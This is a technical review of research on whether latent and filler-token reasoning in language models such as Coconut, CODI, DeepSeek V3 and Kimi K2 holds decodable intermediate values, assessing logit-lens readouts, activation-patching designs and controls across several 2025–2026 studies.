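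In an example from Hao and colleagues, Alex belongs to the categories lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, at 0.33, so a greedy reasoner would have continued from there. But after two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to rorpus, which is reached through grimpus. Over the whole test set, probability was spread across several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues took this to mean that the model keeps several paths open and drops the bad ones as it gets closer to the targets, where categories are easier to judge.

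Such probabilities have simpler explanations. A model that has no information about which option is right will also spread its probability over the options, without following any of them. The readout also depends on more than the thought, because the model runs all its layers again, with the question still in its context, to write the next step. It may compute the candidates at that point rather than read them from the thought.

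Hao and colleagues' accuracy figures gave reason to doubt that Coconut needs its latent thoughts to solve ProsQA. Coconut scored 97.0%. It scored 96.6% with pause tokens in place of the thoughts, and 95.5% with the same staged training but no thoughts. A model trained only on questions and answers scored 76.7%, so nearly all of the gain came from the staged training. Hao and colleagues suggested that computing capacity wasn't what limited accuracy on these puzzles.

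### The same frontier without recurrence

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frontier appears in models without the mechanism supposed to produce it. Their main control was trained on Coconut's schedule but had learned pause tokens at the latent positions, so it never fed a hidden state back as an input. If recurrence drives the search, the frontier shouldn't appear in this model.

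The pause-token control showed a pattern similar to Coconut's. Aswal and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over the candidates, on a scale from 0 (all on one) to 1 (an even spread). Between the first and fourth thoughts, this value fell from 0.47 to 0.14 for Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 for the control. Over the same span, the share of puzzles in which the top candidate was a correct one rose from 65% to 93% for Coconut and from 65% to 97% for the control. Few ProsQA graphs are deep enough to extend the comparison to later thoughts.

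These figures rank the candidates only against each other. After one thought, the candidates' combined probability rounded to zero in both GPT-2 models, so the apparent broad early frontier only ranks words that neither model was likely to write. In the last stage of training, both models learned to answer directly after the thoughts, which may be why a reasoning step had become unlikely there.

A second control supports that explanation. It kept Coconut's recurrence but took 30% of its training updates from other stages of the schedule, so it continued to be trained on written steps after different numbers of thoughts. After one thought, its candidates had a combined probability of 0.97. The accuracy of its top candidate then fell with depth from 91% to 71%, the reverse of the pattern attributed to search. The pattern therefore persisted without recurrence but changed with the training schedule.

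### Arithmetic hits in the controls

Aswal and colleagues made the same comparison for arithmetic. They applied the output layer to the final-layer state at seven positions, from the opening marker to the sixth thought, and counted a hit when the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the written solution. They also tested a model trained only to reason in writing and the original model, which had no training for the task, by forcing both to use latent positions. The table shows each model's hit rate, averaged over the seven positions, and its accuracy on GSM8k in its normal mode.

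| Model | GPT-2: hits | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B: hits | Llama 3.2 1B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Written reasoning only | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| No training for the task | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

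With either base model, the pause-token model has a higher hit rate than CODI but much lower accuracy. With Llama, a model with no training for the task matches CODI's hit rate but solves fewer than 8% of the problems. A paper that reported only CODI's 30.2% might have presented it as evidence of latent reasoning.

The averages understate how well CODI does, though. With GPT-2, its hit rate is 70% to 75% at the first, third, fifth and seventh positions, which is 9 to 12 points above the pause-token model, and at most 0.5% at the others. With Llama, CODI reaches 71.8% at the first position, where the untrained model reaches 34.0%. CODI's results are easier to find at its best positions than the controls' results are, but the difference is too small to attribute most of the hits to CODI's training.

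The alternation isn't unique to CODI either. The GPT-2 model that had only reasoned in writing shows a weaker version, with hit rates of 36% to 52% at the same four positions and 7% to 12% at the positions in between. Since that model never learned to use latent thoughts, its hits look like the by-product described earlier. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that the hits could also come from the probing setup.

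They also test order by counting how often the first thought contains the first written result, the second thought the second result, and so on. Matches fall off quickly in every model, so they conclude that no model keeps an ordered scratchpad. This test is too strict for CODI with GPT-2. If results appear at every second position, the second result should be at the third position, where the test checks for the third result. Many problems also have too few steps for the later thoughts to have a matching result.

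The Llama model trained on the mixed schedule may use values that a readout misses. It has the lowest hit rate of the six, well below the untrained model, but the highest accuracy of the four with latent positions. Removing its thoughts lowered its accuracy from 51.7% to 49.4%, a small drop but probably not due to chance. The thoughts apparently contribute something, although very little can be decoded from them with the logit lens.

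### An answer that is there from the start

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) also studied ProsQA in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, but they used a different readout and got different results. They tested for superposition, meaning that one hidden state represents several candidate continuations at once. They applied the output layer directly to the states at Coconut's latent positions and compared four categories: the correct next step, its wrong neighbors, the final target, and everything else in the graph.

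In a GPT-2 model that reasoned in writing, the correct next step dominated early and the target dominated at the end, as expected from a model that works in steps. In the Coconut model, also based on GPT-2, the target dominated from the first position and the balance barely changed. That model scored 99.0% with six thoughts and 96.6% when it went straight from the question to the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that it finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then carries it through the thoughts.

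One readout of Coconut on these puzzles suggests a widening search, and another suggests that the model has the answer from the start. The models come from separate training runs, which could account for some of the difference, but the methods also differ. Hao and colleagues had the model write another reasoning step, which calls for an intermediate category, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the states directly. A model that already had the answer could produce both results. Only the high accuracy without thoughts favors one interpretation over the other, and that result comes from an intervention rather than a readout.

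The study also covers Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds a model the average of several token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing this mixture with its most probable token left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. However, the mixtures were typically close to a single token already, so the replacement removed little. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 95–5 split between two tokens.

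Another version of the study, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covers only Soft Thinking and the fine-tuned Coconut model, and finds consistent evidence against superposition in both. The fuller version adds a case where the evidence favors superposition.

### What defenders of the readouts can still claim

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. In a two-layer model, the correct next step and its wrong neighbors shared most of the probability at the intermediate thoughts, much as Hao and colleagues' interpretation predicts. This model also needed its thoughts:

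| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

A defender can therefore say that latent thoughts can hold a search frontier, and that models learn to use them this way when they are too shallow to solve the puzzle in one pass. The deeper models showed no such progression. The low scores without thoughts may exaggerate how much the models depend on them. If these puzzles also offer two answers, 13.8% is worse than guessing, and a model that scores so low is probably reacting to an unfamiliar format. Training also helped the readout, because it taught these models to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on.

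Defenders also reply that, in the fine-tuned models, a readout of the final layer may show a single category even if earlier layers hold several. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Qwen2-1.5B equal mixtures of random tokens and found that the readout narrowed sharply in the last layers, but stayed broad when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. They infer that pretraining causes a model to narrow to one word just before its output. They saw the same narrowing in the GPT-2 Coconut model.

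Coconut's decoded frontier may still reflect a real search, even though the pause-token control has a matching one. The control's positions pass through the same layers as Coconut's thoughts, and it was trained on the same schedule, so it may also search at those positions. If so, both frontiers would accurately reflect a search. But the control shows that we can't infer from a visible frontier that recurrence caused it.

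The evidence that models use the decoded values is stronger for arithmetic than for graph search. The expected numbers appear at particular positions, they change when the question changes, and removing the thoughts lowers accuracy in most of the models that Aswal and colleagues trained. Their interventions also show that the thoughts influence arithmetic answers. But all of this would also be true of the toy model that stores an 8 and a 16 and copies the 16. To show that a model uses the 8, a researcher has to change the 8 and check whether the answer changes.

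## Patching a decoded value to see whether the answer follows

Activation patching is the usual way to change a stored value directly. The researcher runs the model on one problem, the donor, and records a hidden state. The researcher then runs the model on another problem, the recipient, and replaces the hidden state at the same place with the recorded one. The recipient's question stays the same.

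### Predicting the answer before the patch

In Cywiński and colleagues' recruitment problem, a group of 3 members gains 5 recruits, and then each of the 8 people brings in 2 more. The lens decoded 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, and the correct answer is 8 + 16 = 24. To test whether the model uses the 16, a researcher replaces the fifth vector with one from a problem whose second value is 18. The patch leaves the 8 unchanged, so a model that uses the stored value should answer 8 + 18 = 26.

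A donor makes a better test if its own answer differs from the recipient's. A team of 9 whose members recruit 2 people each also gives 18, and its answer is 27. If the patched model answers 27, the vector probably carried the donor's answer, or its 9, along with the 18. A team of 6 whose members recruit 3 each gives 18 as well, but its answer is 24, the same as the recipient's. If the model still answers 24 after that patch, it may have ignored the new vector or copied the donor's answer from it. An answer of 26 can't be copied from any donor of this form with a second value of 18, because that donor would need 8 members, and 8 members can't recruit 18 people in equal shares.

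Patching the third vector is more complicated because the model computes the later vectors from it. If the researcher changes the 8 to a 9 and lets the model recompute the rest, the second value should become 9 × 2 = 18 and the answer 9 + 18 = 27. If the researcher also holds the fifth vector at its original 16, the answer should be 9 + 16 = 25. An answer of 26 in the first case would suggest that the model used the new 9 for the multiplication but took an 8 from somewhere else, perhaps the question, for the final addition. Without writing these predictions down beforehand, a researcher could explain almost any answer afterward.

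The readout suggests where to patch, but it can point to the wrong position. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never rank at the top. Patching every latent position is therefore worthwhile. Anyone who does this should choose the best position on one set of problems and report the result on another, because the best of six noisy results will look good by chance.

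### Donors and controls

A single patch replaces the whole vector, including everything in it that has nothing to do with the 16. Three kinds of donor help separate the value from the rest:

| Replacement for the fifth vector | If the model uses the value | If any foreign vector disrupts the model |
|---|---|---|
| From other problems with the same value, 16 | 24 | Wrong answers |
| From other problems with a different value, 18 | 26 | Wrong answers, rarely 26 |
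| Random | Wrong answers, rarely 26 | Wrong answers, rarely 26 |

Averaging the vectors from many problems that share a value makes the first two donors cleaner, because differences between those problems tend to cancel out. But an average may be unlike any vector the model normally produces. The same-value donor is a check on this, because it is also an average and patching it in shouldn't make the model's answers worse.

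Getting the predicted answer after a patch is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because many kinds of damage lower accuracy, as random vectors did with the visual reasoner RoT. Suppose a patch makes 100 correct answers wrong. If it only disrupted the calculation and the new answers were spread evenly over 50 plausible numbers, about 2 of the 100 would match the prediction. If 40 match, disruption can't explain most of those matches.

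In practice, wrong answers tend to fall near the right one, so 26 is a likelier mistake than 61. The researcher can measure how much this matters by patching in a vector for 20, which predicts 28, and counting how often the model answers 26 anyway:

$$\text{effect} = P(26 \mid \text{patch in } 18) - P(26 \mid \text{patch in } 20)$$

It also helps to report how many answers changed to the predicted one, how many stayed the same, and how many changed to something else. A single accuracy figure does not separate the first group from the third.

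Another control is to patch somewhere that shouldn't matter. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which studies written chains of thought, compares patching the reasoning positions with a "placebo" that patches the same number of random positions elsewhere. Its score is the fall in the answer's log-probability, with any rise counted as zero, so a patch that only added noise would still score above zero on average. The placebo shows how much of the score is noise. In the recruitment problem, the second and fourth vectors could serve as placebo positions.

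### Patching CODI's third and fifth vectors

Cywiński and colleagues ran these tests on their CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B. They first varied the number of thoughts. Accuracy on the template problems rose sharply with the fifth thought and didn't improve with the sixth, although the model had always used six in training.

They then filled each of their 20 templates with 10 combinations of numbers and overwrote one latent vector at a time. The replacement was either the average vector from prompts with the same intermediate values, the average from prompts with different values, or a random vector. At the third and fifth vectors, different-value averages notably lowered accuracy, while same-value averages left it unchanged. Neither kind of average had an effect at the other positions. So only two of the six vectors the model feeds back depended on the numbers in the problem, and these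 were the two in which the lens had found the intermediate values.

The other vectors may still do something. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that they represent general mathematical computation, which would be much the same in every problem. Random replacements did no harm at the last two positions, the sixth and seventh, so the model apparently doesn't need those vectors once it has processed the second value. But the model never feeds the seventh vector back, so the evidence comes only from the sixth.

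These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show which wrong answers the model gave. To find out, Cywiński and colleagues replaced the fifth vector with an average vector for a chosen second value and counted how often the model gave the answer that the new value implied. In one version they averaged over prompts from the same template, and in another over prompts from different templates. In a third version they also overwrote the hidden states at the fifth position in every layer. All three versions produced the predicted answer much more often than a random vector did, and without any patch the model almost never gave it.

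The success with different templates is informative because those donors shared the value but not the wording or the story. Still, the model didn't give the predicted answer very often in any version. Cywiński and colleagues call the patch subtle, since it changes a single vector while the prompt still points to the original answer. The model also seems to work out part of the answer at the question's positions, which would often lead it to keep answering 24.

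### Averaging the numbers out of the prompt

Cywiński and colleagues removed the numbers from the prompt's activations to test what the latent vectors can do on their own. For each template, they averaged the activations over 50 versions with different numbers. The averaged activations still represented the structure of the problem but not specific numbers such as 3, 5 or 2, and the model almost never answered correctly from them.

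They then patched in the problem's original latent vectors, and accuracy recovered to about 20%, compared with a baseline of 55% with the normal prompt. Vectors averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values restored about as much accuracy, but vectors for different values restored none.

So the model can sometimes get the right answer from the values stored in the latent vectors, without the numbers in the question. The match between the original vectors and the same-value averages also suggests that these vectors mostly contribute the intermediate values. But within one template, two problems with the same 8 and 16 always have the same answer, so this match alone can't rule out that the vectors also contain the answer, 24. The answer-flip test is better evidence on that point because it can predict an answer that none of the donors had.

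The recovered 20% is a little over a third of normal accuracy. The other 35 points don't necessarily come from a separate calculation in the prompt. Some problems may need both routes, for example if the model takes the 16 from a latent vector and the 8 from the question. The averaged activations are also unlike those of any real prompt, which could lower accuracy by itself. The experiment shows that the stored values can drive the answer, but not what share of ordinary answers they drive.

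### Which steps store and which compute

*Scratchpad Thinking*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reached similar conclusions about a CODI model based on GPT-2 Small. It combined attention analysis, patching and probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a hidden state into features. It describes a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps compute with them. In support of this, changing numerical features hurt performance most at the storage steps, and when the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computing steps.

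Both results concern performance, so they are clearer evidence of where an intervention matters than of which value the model uses. A storage step could be sensitive because it holds the 16, or because unfamiliar input disrupts the model more at that step. Cywiński and colleagues' answer-flip test addresses the second explanation. They see the agreement between the two projects as a sign that their findings aren't specific to one setup.

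The step numbers are harder to reconcile. *neverix's Shortform* describes a small reproduction on GPT-2 in which the lens shows intermediate results at odd-numbered latents and apparently random characters at even-numbered ones. Later latents that need a result attend to the even-numbered latent just after the one where it is readable, so neverix concludes that odd latents compute and even ones store. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #1*, on the Llama version, instead finds readable results at latents 2 and 4 and identifies those with the storage steps. If that count starts from zero, latents 2 and 4 are Cywiński and colleagues' third and fifth vectors. The readable positions then agree, but neverix considers them computing steps, while *Latent Reasoning Sprint #1* considers them storage steps.

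Part of the disagreement may only be about how to describe the same process. A latent vector is the output of one position and the input to the next. The model could compute the 16 at one position and pass it to the next, which could hold it in its keys and values for later positions to read. Replacing the vector between the two positions would change the answer regardless of which one is said to store the 16. To distinguish the two positions' roles, a researcher would have to patch each position's stored keys and values separately.

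### A value decodable at six positions and influential at few

Liang and Pan's modular arithmetic task gives the model less opportunity to get the answer from the prompt by a second route. In the shortest version, the first two inputs give an intermediate value, which the model combines with the third input to get the answer.

Liang and Pan paired problems with the same third input and different intermediate values, then copied the hidden state at one position from one problem (the donor) to the other (the recipient). Suppose the recipient has inputs 3, 4 and 5, which give an intermediate value of 13 and an answer of 16. The donor has inputs 2, 7 and 5, which give 15 and 26. If the model uses the donor's 15 instead of 13, it should calculate 15 × 5 + 1 = 76 and answer 26, the remainder after division by 50.

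They also tested where the answer position gets the intermediate value. When they blocked its attention to the opening marker, the thoughts and the closing marker, accuracy on problems the model had solved fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected by chance. They then restored attention to one of these positions at a time.

| Position | Answer flips to the donor's after a swap | Accuracy with attention to this position restored |
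|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | – | 94% |
| Thought 4 | – | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | 0% | 4% |

A swap at the third thought still affected about half of the answers, but by the fifth the effect had almost vanished. A probe recovers the intermediate value nearly perfectly at all six thoughts, so a value decoded at the fifth or sixth is accurate even though changing it there barely affects the answer.

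The two columns differ for the opening marker. Swapping it has the largest effect, but the answer position can get almost nothing from it directly. This is probably because the thoughts after the marker copy its value, so swapping the marker changes all of those copies. Swapping the fifth thought leaves the copies in the first four unchanged, and the answer position can read those. When the fifth thought's copy is the only one available, the model can use it 47% of the time.

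In this design the predicted answer is always the donor's own answer, so the swap can't by itself distinguish a stored 15 from a stored 26. Another of Liang and Pan's experiments does distinguish them. They gave the model a wrong third input and then restored hidden states from the correct run. If the thoughts held the final answer, restoring them should have recovered it, but this never happened at any of the six thoughts. Restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered every answer. The third input evidently goes directly to the answer position and combines with the intermediate value there.

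When they made the second input wrong instead, restoring the opening marker after the second layer recovered all the answers. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% of them, restoring the second recovered about 70%, and restoring later thoughts recovered none. This agrees with the swap results, and the two tests together are much stronger evidence than the lens results.

The flip rates are far higher than in Cywiński and colleagues' model, probably because the small model can't get the intermediate value any other way. Their Llama model has 16 layers and learned a lot of arithmetic before its latent training, so it has more opportunity to work out the answer from the question.

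### Where the steps disappear

Liang and Pan's model still works in steps when the task adds one more round of arithmetic. The first intermediate value becomes decodable early in the thoughts, and the second is clearest at the closing marker. Restoring states helps mainly at the early thoughts when the error is in either of the first two inputs, and most at the closing marker when it is in the third. Even on this task, some training runs produced only the later value.

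With four or more rounds, only the last value or two can be decoded. Restoring a thought still repairs some errors in earlier inputs, and it works better for inputs nearer the end. Liang and Pan saw the same partial chain with 31 rounds. At that length, varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 or the number of layers from two to seven didn't reliably produce a longer chain.

Their theory quantifies how much information the arithmetic discards. Multiplying by $x$ modulo $m$ merges the possible values in groups of $d = \gcd(x, m)$, so it preserves all the information only when $d = 1$. With a modulus of 50, that holds for 20 of the 49 possible inputs. The chance that the last three inputs all preserve the full value is $(20/49)^3$, or about 7%. With a prime modulus, no step loses information.

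The accuracies, averaged over chains of all lengths up to 31 rounds, mostly fit:

| Modulus | Inputs that lose nothing | Immediate answer | CODI | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 45 | 55% | 39.9% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 46 | 49% | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 48 | 34% | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 49 | 88% | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 41% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

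The share of lossless inputs doesn't fully explain the results, since CODI does much worse with 46 than with 45. The size of the loss probably matters too. With 46, all but one of the lossy inputs merge values only in pairs, while with 45 they merge them in groups of 3 to 15. Liang and Pan found the same division in a second task that replaces arithmetic with lookup tables. In long chains, the last intermediate value remained decodable when some tables merged values, but not when none did.

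They also tested why the values are readable. Removing CODI's distillation term changed little, but when they also removed the training on written solutions, the late values no longer appeared reliably. This supports the suspicion that latent thoughts are readable because the same weights learn to write out the steps, though only for a toy task.

### Reconstructing and steering thoughts in larger models

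Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, extended the work to Coconut and CODI models with three and eight billion parameters. They averaged small groups of neighboring thoughts and trained a linear map to turn each average into the hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step. The map raised cosine similarity to that hidden state by 0.61 over the unchanged thoughts. They concluded that latent vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps.

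That conclusion needs a stronger baseline. Hidden states at the ends of written steps are probably similar across problems, so a map that always returned their average might also score well. Retraining the map with each thought paired to a step from a different problem would show how much of the gain depends on the actual reasoning.

To test whether the models use their thoughts, Chang and colleagues removed, edited and transplanted them:

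| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought toward a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought one gradient step toward the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant another problem's thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 |
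| Transplant another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

They describe the early thoughts as "causal hubs" and say that transplanting thoughts transfers a reasoning plan. The removal results only weakly support the first claim, since about nine in ten answers survive the removal of every thought, and keeping the first one saves only two percentage points more. The claim about plans rests on a directional score of 48.3% for transplanted thoughts, against 30.0% for written reasoning. If that score is the share of cases that moved toward the donor's answer, fewer than half did. The transplanted thoughts changed only one answer in forty.

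The edits have a larger effect, raising the target answer's log-probability by 1.02. This makes the answer about 2.8 times as likely, so the vectors can influence the output. But the gradient step moves the vector in whatever direction favors the correct answer, and that direction needn't involve an intermediate value. The same kind of edit could work even on a vector that the model normally ignores. To test the value itself, a researcher could move a decoded 16 toward 18 and check whether the answer changes to 26.

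Chang and colleagues also used such edits to improve accuracy without retraining. Across five methods, three models, two kinds of latent reasoning and four test sets, every reported gain was between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. On GSM8k's 1,319 test problems, 0.4 points is about five more correct answers. Gains this small mainly suggest that the edits do no harm, and they provide little evidence about whether a stored 16 reaches the answer.

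### Where to make the patch

A patch at a latent position can replace the input vector, the hidden states at every layer, or only the stored keys and values. These patches can give different results even with the same donor.

Replacing the input vector changes what the lens decoded and leaves the rest of the computation to run normally. But the layers at that position still attend to the recipient's question, so they may rebuild the original 16 from it. This may be why Chang and colleagues' transplant of whole thought sequences had so little effect, although their models may not have needed the thoughts.

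With CODI, the researcher also has to choose whether to patch before or after the small network that processes each thought. The choice changes the result when the patch is an average of several vectors, because the network is nonlinear, so averaging its inputs gives a different result from averaging its outputs. A vector from a single donor gives the same result either way, provided it was recorded on the same side of the network as the vector it replaces.

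Overwriting the hidden state at every layer stops the layers from rebuilding the old value. The attention keys and values at that position, and the next thought, then all come from the donor. But the patch also brings in everything else the donor's layers computed there, including information from the donor's question. This makes it harder to attribute a changed answer to the 18 alone, so the same-value control matters more.

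A KV-cache transplant replaces a position's keys and values after the model has processed that position. By then the model has computed the next thought from the original state, so the patch affects only later positions that attend to the patched one. This can separate information that travels through attention from information passed along the chain of thoughts. Both routes matter, since *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* finds that information can skip steps. From the last latent position, information can reach later positions only through attention. In Llama the keys also encode position, so the donor's prompt should have the same number of tokens as the recipient's.

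The choice mattered in a series of informal CODI experiments. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #3* tried to steer the model by adding average differences between activations, which worked on the cached keys and values but not on the hidden states. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4*, the main direction of variation in the hidden states decoded to the closing marker, while the cache showed no interpretable directions. If these results hold generally, the cache is better suited to transplanting a value than to reading one. A researcher can decode the 16 from the hidden state, then transplant the cache entries from a problem with 18 without knowing how those entries encode the number.

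The result also depends on how many positions are patched. Aswal and colleagues ran GPT-2 models on one problem, patched in hidden states from a second, and measured recovery, meaning how far the output moved back toward the second problem's. On arithmetic, patching single thoughts gave little recovery, while patching all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery for Coconut and CODI. On ProsQA, patching the thoughts gave no recovery. A value stored in several positions may therefore need to be patched in all of them at once, but this also replaces every other value in those thoughts. Patching only the decoded position first, and adding others only if the answer doesn't change, gives the clearest results.

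For CODI, restoring the question's positions also recovered much of the output on arithmetic, so the GPT-2 version has the prompt route too. Filler dots have no input vector worth exchanging, so the patch has to go into the hidden states or the cache.

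## A worked case: decoding and transplanting filler positions in large models

Researchers have now carried out most of the procedure for filler positions on two very large models, from checking that the dots help to transplanting the content decoded at those positions.

### From trained dots to untrained gains

Pfau and colleagues also replaced the pair-by-pair solutions in their 3SUM training data with solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones. Dots then gave no benefit in eight of nine training runs. In the ninth, the model still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots. When lists had only six inputs, models learned the task with or without dots.

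In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same design. In the first two layers, the top tokens were mostly digits from the problem and its intermediate sums. Dots began to appear in the third layer, and by the fourth and last, a dot usually ranked first and a digit second. As the model wrote its solution, Bharadwaj replaced each top-ranked dot with the highest-ranked token that wasn't a dot. According to Bharadwaj, this recovered the hidden steps without loss of accuracy, which suggests that the model calculates in its early layers and then overwrites the results with dots.

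That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The lists had only seven inputs, and half of the training data was step-by-step written solutions. Judging by Pfau and colleagues' results, this model probably didn't need its dots and may never have learned to use them. The digits also have a simpler explanation, since the model had learned to write digits at those positions in half its training examples. Once the modified rule picks a digit, the model continues from it as it would in a written solution, so it may be solving the problem again in text. Bharadwaj didn't patch the digits, so the study shows only that they are decodable.

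Large models benefit from filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt reported this in 2025 and 2026 for recent Gemini and Claude models, as Brauer and colleagues recount. For example, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models and found that the gains vary a great deal. They gave each model ten worked examples and a new problem, followed by the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, and had it answer immediately. These are five of the results, on nested arithmetic and on multiplication of four-digit numbers:

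| Model | Arithmetic: without and with filler | Multiplication: without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

Their largest reported gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The researchers couldn't force that model to answer immediately, and it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases. They discarded those answers, so the remaining problems were probably the easier ones.

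The choice of filler can also affect scores for reasons unrelated to hidden computation. Using animal names as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model produced very long outputs instead of short answers.

Filler can raise accuracy even when the model isn't working on the problem at the filler positions. On multiplication without worked examples, counting tokens raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Claude Opus 4.5 may be different. Filler raised its multiplication score by 9 points when placed after the question, but by less than 2 when placed before it, where the filler can't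 attend to the question.

### Four tasks with a known hidden value

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose correct solution involves an intermediate value that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They used DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). Each prompt contained five worked examples with filler, a question, more filler and the word "Answer", along with an instruction to reply immediately.

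| Task | Example | Hidden value | DeepSeek V3: without and with filler | Kimi K2: without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
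| System of equations | bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21; what is 2 × cad − 29? | 79 | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations. The figures with filler are near the peak across the different filler lengths, so they slightly overstate the gains. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on one-fact addition, but the same numbers or letters in scrambled order did about 10 points worse. Filler before the question did not help.

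DeepSeek's net gain on two-fact addition is small because counting filler changed answers in both directions. Of 1,500 answers, 135 went from wrong to right, and the reported significance level implies that roughly 80 went from right to wrong. Most of DeepSeek's correct answers on this task would probably have been correct without filler. The equations are a better test of whether the filler positions matter, since filler roughly doubles both models' accuracy there.

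The effect also appears in Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing. When its written reasoning was suppressed, filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. When asked to produce the filler itself, the model followed the required format in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

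### Where the addends and the sum become readable

Filler shifts some of the answer position's attention from the question to the dots. In DeepSeek without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that share falls to 3–4%, and the dots receive 13% when there are ten and 18% when there are a hundred. The dots in turn attend to the question and to earlier dots. Attention shows only which positions the model could be reading from, so Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what those positions contain.

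For two-fact addition with ten dots, they compared the top-ranked number at every layer and position with the true values. On the 244 problems that DeepSeek answered correctly, the first addend was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, where it ranked first in 78.7% of cases at layer 50. The second addend was easiest to read at one of the dots, where it ranked first in 57.8% of cases at layer 51. The sum appeared at the answer position in the last layers and ranked first in 88.5% of cases at layer 59. With a Jacobian lens, all three values were clearest at the same layers and positions, and the rates were within two percentage points of these.

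When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, the addends still appeared in the readouts but the correct sum generally did not. This is expected at the answer position, because a readout just below the output usually matches the model's answer. The filler dots provide better evidence. When the researchers pooled the readouts across them, the correct sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of right answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. Both addends were among the top two for 34.0% of right answers and 55.4% of wrong ones, partly because the sum rarely took one of the two places when the answer was wrong.

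They interpret this as a failure to combine facts that the model had retrieved. That seems plausible, but they searched only for the correct sum, so they couldn't distinguish a model that added wrongly from one that never added. On questions about capital cities, they found the hidden value less often when the model answered wrongly. The rate fell from 58.3% to 47.9% for DeepSeek and from 57.5% to 41.6% for Kimi, so the models probably failed to retrieve the city in some of those cases.

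When DeepSeek writes out its steps for the equations, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it. With 25 filler dots instead, the values appear across the dots at successively deeper layers, in the same order as when the model answers without filler. This pattern looks more like one pass through the layers spread over many positions than a written solution with the words removed. It also fits the theory that filler adds parallel computation but no extra sequential steps. But the comparison is only visual and covers one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms.

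### A decoder that needs no labels

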